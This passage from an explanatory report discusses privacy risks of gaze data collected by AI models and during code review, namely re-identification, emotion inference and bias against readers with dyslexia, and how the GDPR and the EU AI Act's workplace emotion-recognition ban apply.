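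According to *A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data* (2021), many such inferences require knowing what the person was looking at, but identification can work from raw eye movements alone. An AI assistant that records gaze has both the eye movements and the text being read, because it displays the text. Säuberli and colleagues consider it possible to identify the people in their published data, but only with disproportionate effort. A company that records the same users every day, under their own accounts, would find identification much easier.

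Gaze data collected to check whether people read code could easily be used for surveillance of their emotions. *A Multimodal Approach Combining Biometrics and Self-Report Instruments for Monitoring Stress* (2025) describes a study by Vrzakova and colleagues of 37 professional developers reviewing code. Classifiers using only gaze data distinguished positive from negative emotions with 85.8% accuracy and low from high arousal with 76.6% accuracy.

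Hadar and colleagues warn that systems based on their goal decoder could be unreliable or biased for people reading in a second language and for people with reading or cognitive impairments. For example, an attention monitor could mistake the normal eye movements of someone with dyslexia for confusion. Hadar and colleagues also want any real application to require users' explicit consent.

### Which European laws apply

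The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers gaze records that relate to an identifiable person. Its *Chapter I General provisions* defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics "which allow or confirm the unique identification" of someone. Eye movements are a behavioural characteristic, but whether the stricter rules for biometric data apply depends on how the records are used. Thomas Helbing argues in his legal commentary *Biometric Data (Article 4(14) GDPR)* that the processing must aim at unique identification. Otherwise the ordinary rules for personal data apply.

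Under this interpretation, a log of which paragraphs an employee viewed would be ordinary personal data, but using gaze to verify who is reading would involve biometric data. The same article defines health data separately, so a system that inferred dyslexia or depression could face stricter rules even if it never identified anyone by their eyes.

The EU's AI Act also bans emotion recognition at work under Article 5(1)(f), with exceptions for medical and safety purposes (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The ban extends to education but not to other settings (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*), so it wouldn't stop a chatbot company from analysing the emotions of users at home. The Act's definition covers only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025).

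A company's gaze records may fall within this definition even if it doesn't use them to identify people. Recital 14 of the Act refers to the GDPR's definition of biometric data, but adds that such data can also be used to recognize emotions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret the ban but are not binding.

Logging which lines a reviewer viewed doesn't involve inferring emotion or intention, so it appears to be allowed at work, subject to the GDPR. Using the same recordings to detect frustration would be much harder to defend, and monitoring attention comes closer to the ban than logging does. Logging is also the easiest to make private, because software on the reviewer's own computer could record whether each passage was viewed and then delete the eye-movement data.
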